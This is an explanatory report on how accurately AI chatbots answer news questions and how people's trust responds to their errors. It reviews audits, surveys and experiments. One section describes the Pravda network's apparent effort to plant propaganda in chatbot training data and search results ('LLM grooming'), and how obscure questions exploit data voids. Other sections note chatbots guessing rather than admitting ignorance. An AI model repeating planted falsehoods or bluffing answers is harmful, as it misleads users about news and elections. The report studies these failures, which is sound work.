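The chatbots gained 14 correct answers and 17 false ones by answering everything. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a false answer loses *d* points. The 2024 chatbots then score 51 − 18*d* and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35*d*. The 2024 chatbots score higher when *d* is more than 14/17, or about 0.8. So the chatbots that declined more often are better if a false answer about the news does as much harm as a correct one does good. In the usual tests of language models, *d* is zero,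 which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a figure of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The overall error rate also depends on how much a model knows. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses at 59% of the rest is wrong about 6% of the time, and one that knows half and guesses at 11% of the rest is wrong nearly as often. The test covers general knowledge, so it doesn't show how the same models handle the day's news.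 But the range from 4% to 59% suggests that companies can largely control how often their models guess.

Refusals can also count as failures. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, an audit for NewsGuard, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that are sensitive in Beijing. The measure that rose from 18% to 35% did not count refusals as errors. Counting them makes some sense, because a user who asks whether a piece of propaganda is true and gets no answer is no better off. But the 53% combines refusals with false statements, which are a different problem.

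### Falsehoods planted on purpose

The errors described so far were accidents. In February 2024 the French government agency Viginum exposed a network of websites, now usually called Pravda, that spreads pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites, of which about 40 are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The sites publish almost nothing original and mostly recycle material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

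The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the articles were meant for machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). Planted text could reach an AI answer through a model's training or through a web search. Developers can leave the sites out of their training text, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing for a new European model, but a company also has to keep them out of its search results to stop the text from reaching answers that way.

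In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's falsehoods in 33% of their answers. The figure spread widely. That autumn, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or its grading rules. They also thought that some of the questions were obscure and designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and that NewsGuard had counted answers as repeating a false claim when they mentioned it only to flag it as disinformation.

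On 22 April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one four times in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods already debunked by the press, and five concerned details found almost only on sites in the Pravda network, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed the falsehood and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim, but about a third of the others presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports".

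All 34 of those answers came in response to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none came in response to the well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever exists. If the network had succeeded in grooming the models, its influence should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They admit that their test was small and that they cannot rule out other explanations.

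The evidence fits the data-void explanation given by Alyukov and colleagues better than the idea that models have absorbed a lot of Russian propaganda. Their explanation is less reassuring than it sounds because, as they accept, people can create data voids deliberately. If a propagandist invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia, no newspaper will have covered the event, so the invented story fills the void. In practice, the distinction matters most for the remedy. If the problem lay in the models, companies would have to retrain them, whereas journalists and fact-checkers can fill a void by publishing.

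In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported on a trial of ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. From February, before publishing each fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to the models, and they asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Most concerned images or videos. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model all treated a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. All three gave corrected answers once the fact-check was online, and Grok also dropped a false claim about a lease in Manchester. Some answers were still wrong after publication. Grok corrected a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

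Full Fact gave no total for the questions it asked, so the 39 errors cannot become a rate. It also had no comparison group of claims that nobody checked, and some answers might have improved anyway as other coverage appeared. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a connection for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its public website debunked the same claims when it tried them. (Its retest came after the fact-checks were online, so it doesn't show what Gemini would have told users on the day.)

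Data voids are also larger in some languages than in others. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten pro-China falsehoods, using both neutral questions and questions that assumed the falsehood was true. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence that they had, but in Mandarin it confirmed the petition and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

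The subject made a bigger difference than the language. Chatbots repeated falsehoods about Taiwan 35% of the time and those about the West 20% of the time. NewsGuard's Lin and Blachez think the likely reason is that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media face little competition. Alyukov and colleagues, who disputed NewsGuard's figures, gave much the same explanation for the Pravda results. The figures for individual chatbots are less reliable because each rests on only 20 answers per language. Meta's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, for example, means five false answers instead of two. Some of the versions that NewsGuard lists, such as Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, were also old by July 2026.

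### Chatbots against search engines

None of these audits examined what people would have found without a chatbot. NPR, the American public radio network, did so in July 2026 with NewsGuard's help, in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025, each with a fact-check. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the falsehood was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the loaded question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

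NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web. NPR ran them through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and also collected the AI search summaries from the first three. It then graded each AI answer by asking:

- whether the answer began with a correct yes or no, or, for a loaded question, began by challenging the premise;
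- whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point;
- whether it reached the right conclusion.

An answer that passed on all three points counted as a debunk, and one that failed on all three was a complete fail. NPR called anything in between muddled and treated it as a kind of failure. The reviewers judged only the central claim.

The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question, and Gemini traced the story to a Russian disinformation campaign. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, said a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". In one of the muddled cases, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*,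 which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no official source had confirmed the number. The answer might have passed under more lenient grading rules, although many readers would have stopped before the caveat.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only failures to challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. A single good link was enough for a pass, even if a user had to pick it out from several bad ones. By this measure, chatbots still failed less often than search engines. AI search summaries failed more often than search engines, though overall they debunked most of the narratives. Google's summaries usually debunked the claim, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

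Google disputed the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint, and Microsoft stopped showing summaries for the failed Bing searches that NPR sent it. Google's point about normal use is fair. Its summaries appeared for 27 of NPR's 30 questions but for only 7.5% of the trending political searches that Xu and colleagues ran. Those searches were mostly short phrases, not full questions. But the objection applies equally to the search results NPR used for comparison, so it doesn't explain why the chatbots did better than search engines on the same questions.

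The test also supports the idea of data voids. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his research, AI tools gave more false answers where reliable sources were scarce and dubious ones were plentiful. NPR asked all its questions in English, the language in which reliable sources are easiest to find.

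### Who does the testing

All audits of this kind involve interests, and those with the most alarming figures often come from organisations that benefit from concern about AI errors. NewsGuard makes money from its database of false claims, and Forum AI's business is evaluating AI systems. Companies that worry about errors are more likely to want these services. AI companies, on the other hand, have an interest in showing that errors are rare. The table shows who ran each audit, how hard its questions were and, where available, the figure closest to a plain error rate.

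| Audit | Who ran it | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Public broadcasters whose reporting chatbots reuse | Real audience questions | 20% of answers significantly inaccurate |
| Forum AI | A start-up that evaluates AI | Wide range of news topics, some provocatively worded | About 30% of answers with a factual error |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Stanford-led researchers, some with ties to the AI company Together AI | Details of the day's BBC news | 12% of multiple-choice answers wrong |
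| Xu and colleagues | University researchers with US public funding | Trending Google searches | 11% of claims unsupported |
| Alyukov and colleagues | University researchers | Russian falsehoods, mostly obscure | 5% of answers confirmed the falsehood |
| Lin and Blachez | NewsGuard | Pro-China falsehoods, half the questions loaded | 24% (English) and 33% (Mandarin) repeated the falsehood |
| NPR | A public broadcaster, with NewsGuard | State-backed falsehoods, half the questions loaded | About 25% not fully debunked |
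| Full Fact | A fact-checking charity | Claims it was about to debunk | 39 major errors, no rate |

The academic audits report lower failure rates than the commercial ones. Bias could explain the gap, but so could differences in their questions and grading rules. Wack's audits tested some of the same chatbots as NewsGuard's, with similar claims, and found failure rates in a similar range.

### What ordinary users probably get

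Nobody outside the AI companies has graded a representative sample of the questions people ask chatbots about politics. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish summary data on how people use chatbots, so that researchers can weight their questions to match. Until then, audits built on everyday questions are the best guide.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. The chatbots made more mundane errors, giving outdated figures as current and presenting rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such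 errors could still mislead a voter about which documents to bring to a polling station.

When people ask chatbots clearly worded questions about recent news, between one in ten and one in three answers probably contain a factual error, depending on the chatbot, the length of the answer and the strictness of the grader. The rate is near the lower end for single facts that many English-language outlets have reported and near the upper end for long answers. It may be higher still for local news in languages like Hindi, and it can be much higher when the user repeats a rumour or misremembers an event. People who type a few words about politics into Google usually see no AI search summary.

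Even at the lower rate of one wrong answer in ten, someone who asks a chatbot a dozen questions about the news in a month has a 72% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Many of the errors are like the share price that was off by a few dollars, and users have little reason to check a figure that looks so precise.

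## What surveys show about trust in AI answers and in news

In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of people who use AI chatbots for news said they trusted news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. This is the opposite of what we would expect if errors made people distrust chatbots, because users see more of the errors.

These figures come from the Digital News Report 2026, the institute's annual survey of news audiences. Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets answered it online in January and February 2026. The survey therefore leaves out people without internet access, which matters little in Britain but a lot in India or Kenya. Online panels also tend to attract people who are better educated and more politically active than average.

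Across the 48 markets, 20% of respondents trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Only 10% use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call them their main source. Non-users make up nine-tenths of the sample, so they largely determine the overall figure:

(0.10 × 44%) + (0.90 × 17%) ≈ 20%.

The finding that a fifth of people trust chatbots for news is therefore mostly a finding about people who don't use them for news.

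People who distrust chatbots tend to avoid them, so the gap between users and non-users doesn't prove that using a chatbot makes people trust it. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked non-users why they don't use chatbots, 45% cited doubts about accuracy as a major reason and another 30% as a minor one. Using chatbots may also raise trust, either because most answers are right or because users don't notice the errors. Researchers can't separate these explanations by surveying each person only once.

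The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 1,036 American adults in July and August for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Chatbots were the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government. But the share of Americans with little or no trust in them had fallen from 81% in 2024 to 71%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Whatever errors Americans saw over those two years, distrust fell as use grew, with the share who never used chatbots for this purpose dropping from 69% to 51%.

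### Why the figures run from 6% to 50%

In Britain, 6% of people trust news from chatbots, according to the *Digital News Report 2026*. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, based on a survey of about 12,000 people in Argentina, Britain, Denmark, France, Japan and the United States, found that 20% of people in Britain trust ChatGPT and 40% trust AI search summaries. The institute asked different groups about different things in the two surveys, so the lower 2026 figure does not mean that trust collapsed.

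The 40% covers only people who remembered seeing an AI search summary in the past week. They were 64% of the British sample, so the figure is about 26% of everyone surveyed. The question also covered all searches, including those for recipes and train times, and many respondents said they were more careful with health and politics. Naming a product also changes the result. Across the six countries, 29% trusted ChatGPT, but 27% had never heard of it. Among those who had, about 40% trusted it.

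| Who answered | What the question was about | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The public, 48 markets, 2026 | News from AI chatbots | 20% |
| People who use chatbots for news, 48 markets, 2026 | News from AI chatbots | 44% |
| The public, six countries, 2025 | ChatGPT | 29% |
| People who had recently seen AI search summaries, six countries, 2025 | Those summaries | 50% |
| American adults, 2026 | Information about the government from chatbots | 7% |

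The answer options also affect the results. The 50% combines people who "strongly" and "somewhat" trust AI search summaries. Another 20% distrust them, and most of the rest are neutral. AP-NORC's 7% includes only people who trust chatbots "a great deal" or "quite a bit", not the 22% who trust them "a moderate amount". By that standard, even public television and radio, the most trusted source on the list, reach only 27%. The same Americans answered more favorably when AP-NORC asked how often chatbot results are based on facts. In that question, 16% said always or often, nearly the same as the 18% who said so of media reporting.

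In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey, more people trusted the news than ChatGPT in five of the six countries. The exception was Argentina, where 31% trusted the news and 37% trusted ChatGPT. In Denmark, 72% trusted the news and 32% trusted ChatGPT. A chatbot's mistakes could do more damage to a trusted press like Denmark's because it has more trust to lose, but fewer Danes would believe a chatbot over a newspaper.

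### What people say they do with the answers

Figures in the Digital News Report imply that about four in nine people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The report's much-quoted figure of 4% is a share of all respondents in the 27 markets where the institute asked, and only 9% of those respondents use chatbots for news. Both numbers are rounded, so the true share of users who click through could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% directly beside the 44% of users who trust chatbots, which makes it look as if hardly any users check. The matching figure for search engines is 19% of all respondents, which is higher largely because far more people use search engines for news.

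People who click through from chatbots are more likely than search users to want to verify the news or find out more about the source, and less likely to want more detail (51%, compared with 59% of search users). So at least some chatbot users want to check the answers they get.

In the 2025 survey, however, 46% of people who trusted AI search summaries said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Distrust therefore doesn't seem to be why most people go to the sources. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use the links mainly to read further, or that they may come to trust the summaries because the linked pages support them. If the second explanation is right, checking mostly reassures people. Most people who distrust the summaries don't regularly use the links to check whether their distrust is justified.

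A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is limited, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there may have good reasons to want an opinion from outside the national press. But when a chatbot judges an outlet, its errors can affect trust in that outlet more directly than usual. The survey had no question about whether a chatbot's judgment had changed anyone's mind about an outlet.

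All of these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and people like to say they check sources. Some respondents may not know whether they have read an AI answer. In France, 29% said they had seen an AI search summary in the past week, although Google, which handles about nine in ten French searches, had apparently not launched its summaries there. A few of these people will have used Bing or another search engine, but others had probably mistaken something else for an AI answer. All of them were then asked whether they trusted what they had seen.

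### Why trust in news fell

The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that trust in news fell in 29 of 48 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. Chatbot use rose in the same year, but that alone does not show that AI errors caused the decline.

Chatbot users are too few to account for much of the fall by themselves. They are 10% of respondents, so one in ten of them would have to stop trusting the news to lower the overall figure by one point. Errors could still reach more people through AI search summaries. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that 60% read such summaries, while 13% used chatbots for news. People can also hear about errors without seeing any themselves.

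If spill-over on that scale were happening, trust in both chatbots and news outlets should fall. But in the United States between 2024 and 2026, distrust of chatbots declined, and high trust in news outlets held steady or edged up in AP-NORC's polls. The share of people with high trust stayed at 22% for national television news, and rose from 18% to 20% for national newspapers and from 23% to 27% for public television and radio. These rises are small enough to be due to chance. High trust in federal agencies did fall, from 18% to 11%.

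The pattern across countries is less clear. Chatbot use for news grew most in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and three of the four sharpest falls in trust were in Asia or Latin America. But people in these regions also get much of their news through social media and other platforms, which could lower trust regardless of chatbot use. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly and see whether those who start using chatbots lose trust in news faster than similar people who don't.

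The Digital News Report attributes low trust in news to audiences moving to platforms they trust less, politicians attacking the press, and a wider distrust of institutions.

The move to platforms can lower trust even if nobody's opinion of any source changes. Social media and video networks have now overtaken both television news and news organisations' own websites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news. Suppose that half of the people who rely on news organisations trust most of the news they see, but only a quarter of those who rely on platforms do. These invented figures show what happens when people move from one to the other:

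| Main source of news | Trust most news | Share of people, before | Share of people, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Social media and video platforms | 25% | 40% | 52% |

Overall trust before the move is (0.60 × 50%) + (0.40 × 25%) = 40%. Afterwards it is (0.48 × 50%) + (0.52 × 25%) = 37%. Overall trust could fall even if each source became more trusted. For example, if trust rose by one point in both groups, overall trust after the move would be 38%, still two points lower than before.

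Chatbots can account for only a tiny part of this shift so far. If 1% of people moved from news organisations to chatbots, and only 20% of them trusted the news they found there, overall trust would fall by 0.3 percentage points.

Attacks by politicians could help explain why American opinion of the press divides by party. In AP-NORC's poll, 45% of Republicans said that media reporting is rarely or never based on facts, compared with 18% of Democrats. A general distrust of institutions fits the American figures less well. Between 2024 and 2026, when a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies fell from 72% to 41%, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. People seem to trust the agencies more when their own party runs them. The accuracy of chatbots could not explain why trust rose in one party and fell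 in the other.

Newsrooms' use of AI might also lower trust in news. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected AI to make news less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected the reverse by 19 points. Only a third thought that journalists routinely check what AI produces before publishing it. That share was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. Suspicion of newsroom AI may be reducing trust, or people who already distrust journalists may assume the worst about how they use AI. Either way, readers could hold this suspicion without having seen a chatbot make a mistake.

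### Elections and telling real from fake

Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 85% of American adults thought AI-generated content would spread false information about that year's midterm elections. In the Digital News Report, concern about false news rose four points to 62%. However, people can easily agree that fakes will circulate without having seen one or been deceived. In the Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), about one in three adults named voter fraud, rather than misleading information, as the greatest threat to the elections.

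In 2026, 37% of Americans told AP-NORC that it was easy to tell what is true, about the same as in 2024 (36%). The share who called it difficult was highest in October 2019, at 47%, before ChatGPT existed and when few people had seen a convincing deepfake. It is now 28%. On information about the government, 34% said AI would make it harder to know what is true, 22% said it would make it easier, and 43% expected no difference.

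The share of Americans who found it easy to tell whether election information was true fell from 38% in 2024 to 30% in 2026. At least part of the decline probably reflects less attention to a less prominent election. The 2024 poll took place in a presidential election year, and the share closely following elections and politics dropped from 52% to 41% between the two polls. The share who found it easy to learn how to register to vote also fell, from 71% to 63%, although that has little to do with fake information.

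There is some evidence that people put less weight on photographs and videos than they used to, as they would if deepfakes made recordings less convincing. In 2020, 34% of Americans said they would be very likely to consider something factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it. By 2026 the figure was 29%, while the share who said this was unlikely to persuade them had risen from 18% to 26%. But confidence in information verified by scientists fell by more, from 63% to 49%, and that decline is not usually attributed to deepfakes. Photographs and videos may have lost credibility because of AI, or because Americans became harder to convince in general.

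Americans' comfort with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate varies more by age than by party. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 48% of Americans aged 30 to 49 would be comfortable doing so, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over. Majorities of both Democrats (63%) and Republicans (59%) were uncomfortable with the idea. The survey had only 1,000 respondents, so the four-point gap between parties could easily be due to chance.

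Young people use AI more than older people do but don't trust it much more. In the six countries of the 2025 survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 24 had used ChatGPT in the past week, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. Among people who had seen AI search summaries, 54% of the youngest group trusted them, compared with 46% of the oldest. Gottfried and colleagues found that American adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to have a bad effect on society. Political actors who hope to exploit doubt about AI would therefore find it among heavy users as well as people who avoid the technology.

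### Why trust cannot be compared with accuracy

The share of people who trust chatbots doesn't show whether they trust them too much. The 44% in the Digital News Report is a share of users, while an accuracy rate in an audit is a share of answers. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and 44% of its users believe every answer while the rest believe none, nobody's trust matches its accuracy. If every user instead thinks each answer has an 80% chance of being right, their trust matches its accuracy on average, but the share who say they trust it could be almost any figure, depending on how many consider 80% good enough.

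To measure calibration, researchers would have to check the accuracy of a set of AI answers, then show them to people and ask how likely each one was to be right.

In August 2025, Pew asked 5,153 Americans about news from chatbots. Among those who get any news this way, about half said they at least sometimes come across news they think is inaccurate, and only 24% found it easy to tell what was true. This supports the claim that some users notice errors, or believe they do. But nobody checked the suspected errors, and some may have been accurate reports that the reader disliked. According to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% of adults get news from chatbots often or sometimes and 16% rarely. Nearly two-thirds of the people who answered the question about inaccuracy were therefore rare users, many of whom may have read too few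 answers to come across an error.

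## How people react when an AI answer turns out to be wrong

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested how an error affects people's trust in a chatbot. In June 2025, 5,151 American AI users each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant daily and keep it in direct sunlight. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated the chatbot again.

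Before the reveal, participants rated the correct answers 3.78 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. Trust in the chatbot differed even less between those who saw the correct answer and those who saw a wrong one. A random person from the first group had roughly a 52% chance of reporting more trust than a random person from the second, which is hardly better than a coin toss. After the reveal, that chance was about 91%.

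People react strongly to an error once they know about it. Among participants whose screenshot showed how confident the chatbot was, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. But participants had never used the chatbot, and the researchers had just told them it was wrong and asked them to take that into account. The experiment doesn't show how long the loss of trust lasted, and none of the questions were about news.

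Even these figures leave room for trust to survive frequent errors. If gains and losses simply added up, a chatbot that was right four times out of five would gain trust overall, because four gains of 0.45 outweigh one loss of 1.42. (This is only a rough guide, since trust can't keep rising on a five-point scale.)

### Errors that nobody points out

Outside an experiment, users are rarely told whether an AI's answer was correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that matters. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model's answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending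 on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's original answer.

In the fifth conversation, 95% of the students with the reliable assistant adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose assistant had been right half the time. The assistant that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61%. When it disagreed with students, it had persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate probably rose in the fifth because the researchers had chosen a question the student felt unsure about, whereas the student had felt confident about the earlier ones. Distrust that people learn on familiar subjects may therefore give them little protection on unfamiliar ones, which are mostly what they ask chatbots about.

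Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that students who got no feedback didn't learn to distrust an unreliable assistant. They followed it 48% of the time and a reliable one 38% of the time. Students who learned the correct answers followed the unreliable assistant 21% of the time and the reliable one 67%. People get this kind of feedback from the news for some errors but not others. Someone who hears from ChatGPT that Francis is still pope will soon find out otherwise, but someone who gets a wrong figure for the share of merchant sailors who are Indian may never come across the correct one.

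A short calculation shows how many errors can go unnoticed. Take a chatbot with an error in 20% of its answers, and a user who notices one error in ten. The chance that a given answer contains an error the user notices is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, so the chance of noticing none in 50 answers is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a chatbot makes about ten errors in 50 answers and users notice one error in ten, more than a third of users would notice none and think the chatbot had a perfect record. Users would notice one error on average, and might conclude that the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time. The result depends heavily on how observant people are. A user who notices one error in three has only about a 3% chance of noticing none.

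Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, and 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate response in the previous 30 days. This happened only rarely for 27%, which leaves 53% who noticed errors at least sometimes, close to the "about half" that Pew found among people who get news from chatbots. Under the assumptions above, users would have to receive about 80 answers a month for only 19% to notice no errors, as in this survey. Either these people use chatbots a lot, or they notice more than one error in ten, or some of the errors they remember were correct answers that they didn't believe.

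### What people do once they have noticed

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. About two-thirds of the users said they had encountered a hallucination. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss.

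The 31% figure needs careful interpretation because the questionnaire itself included an example of a hallucination, and some participants lost trust when they saw it. One said that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. These participants lost trust because they learned that hallucinations exist, not because they had caught one. The participants were also recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and e-mail, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

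Few of them stopped using ChatGPT. Some went back to ordinary Google searches for information, and others kept using ChatGPT but were more suspicious of it. About one in ten said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right. This is closer to calibrated trust than to a collapse of trust, although people can only adjust for the errors they know about.

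*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), an experiment on how chatbots should apologise, sorted people's comments on different kinds of error and found similarly mixed reactions. After a hallucination, 18% of comments expressed distrust, 20% made trust conditional on the chatbot's future performance, and another 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes. People were more relaxed about a biased answer, which 40% of comments described as a minor error. If that holds for political bias too, the faults that worry broadcasters most may not be those that make users lose trust in a chatbot.

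How much people bid to use an AI tool is a more reliable measure of how they react to its errors than their comments are. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. If they expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, using it would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, respectively.

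| Failures seen in ten attempts | Expected reward | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Four extra failures reduced the expected reward by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6 cents. People were too wary of the tool when it seldom failed, and reacted only weakly as it got worse. They had to write their own instructions for it, so some of their caution may reflect doubts about their own skill. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. A chatbot that gets a simple fact wrong, such as the name of the pope, may therefore embarrass its maker without putting people off more than a harder mistake would.

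### Confidence labels and sources

One proposed remedy is a factuality indicator, which is displayed with an answer to help readers judge whether it is right. Warren and colleagues tested five kinds. Three showed the chatbot's confidence, one as a "high" or "low" label, one as the same information in a more prominent bubble, and one as a percentage (85% or 30%). A fourth showed icons for the sources, and a fifth combined the icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". A control group saw only the answer.

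Participants rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The same groups rated correct answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The label therefore influenced people as much as whether the answer was right, even though the researchers had assigned it regardless of correctness. Such a label would improve people's judgement if it were accurate and harm it if it were not. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust no longer depended on the type of indicator. However, when the answer was wrong, trust fell more if the label had been confident, presumably because it had raised expectations.

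People also disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues heard three interpretations of a confidence percentage: the probability that the answer was right, the proportion of the answer that was right, and the proportion taken from the source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, which would make checking it again pointless. Most of the eight preferred percentages to words, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust.

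In other studies, sources have worked better than labels or explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people doubt an AI answer, check it and act on it. It stresses that these are separate steps, because someone can doubt an answer and still follow it. In one large experiment it describes, adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete, without making it easier to check as sources do.

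General reminders did worse. Medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its advice on diagnoses about as readily as students who didn't see it. In another experiment, with 400 participants, researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left people to work out the answer. Each reduced excessive reliance in at least some cases, but people generally got no better at choosing when to rely on the AI, so the effect was close to general scepticism. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. For news, this could mean telling people that the chatbot is weak on death tolls that are still changing, or on local stories in Hindi.

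Most people don't check every AI answer. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always verify AI answers, although about 95% said they do so some of the time. In the study by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verify. The samples and questions differed, but such a wide gap is another reason not to take these self-reports at face value.

### Why the outlet can take the blame

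AI answers about news often name an outlet, and that outlet can lose readers' trust over a mistake it did not make. When the broadcasters' testers asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it cited a satirical segment on Radio France and linked to a video from *The Telegraph*. A reader who noticed a mistake might reasonably blame either outlet.

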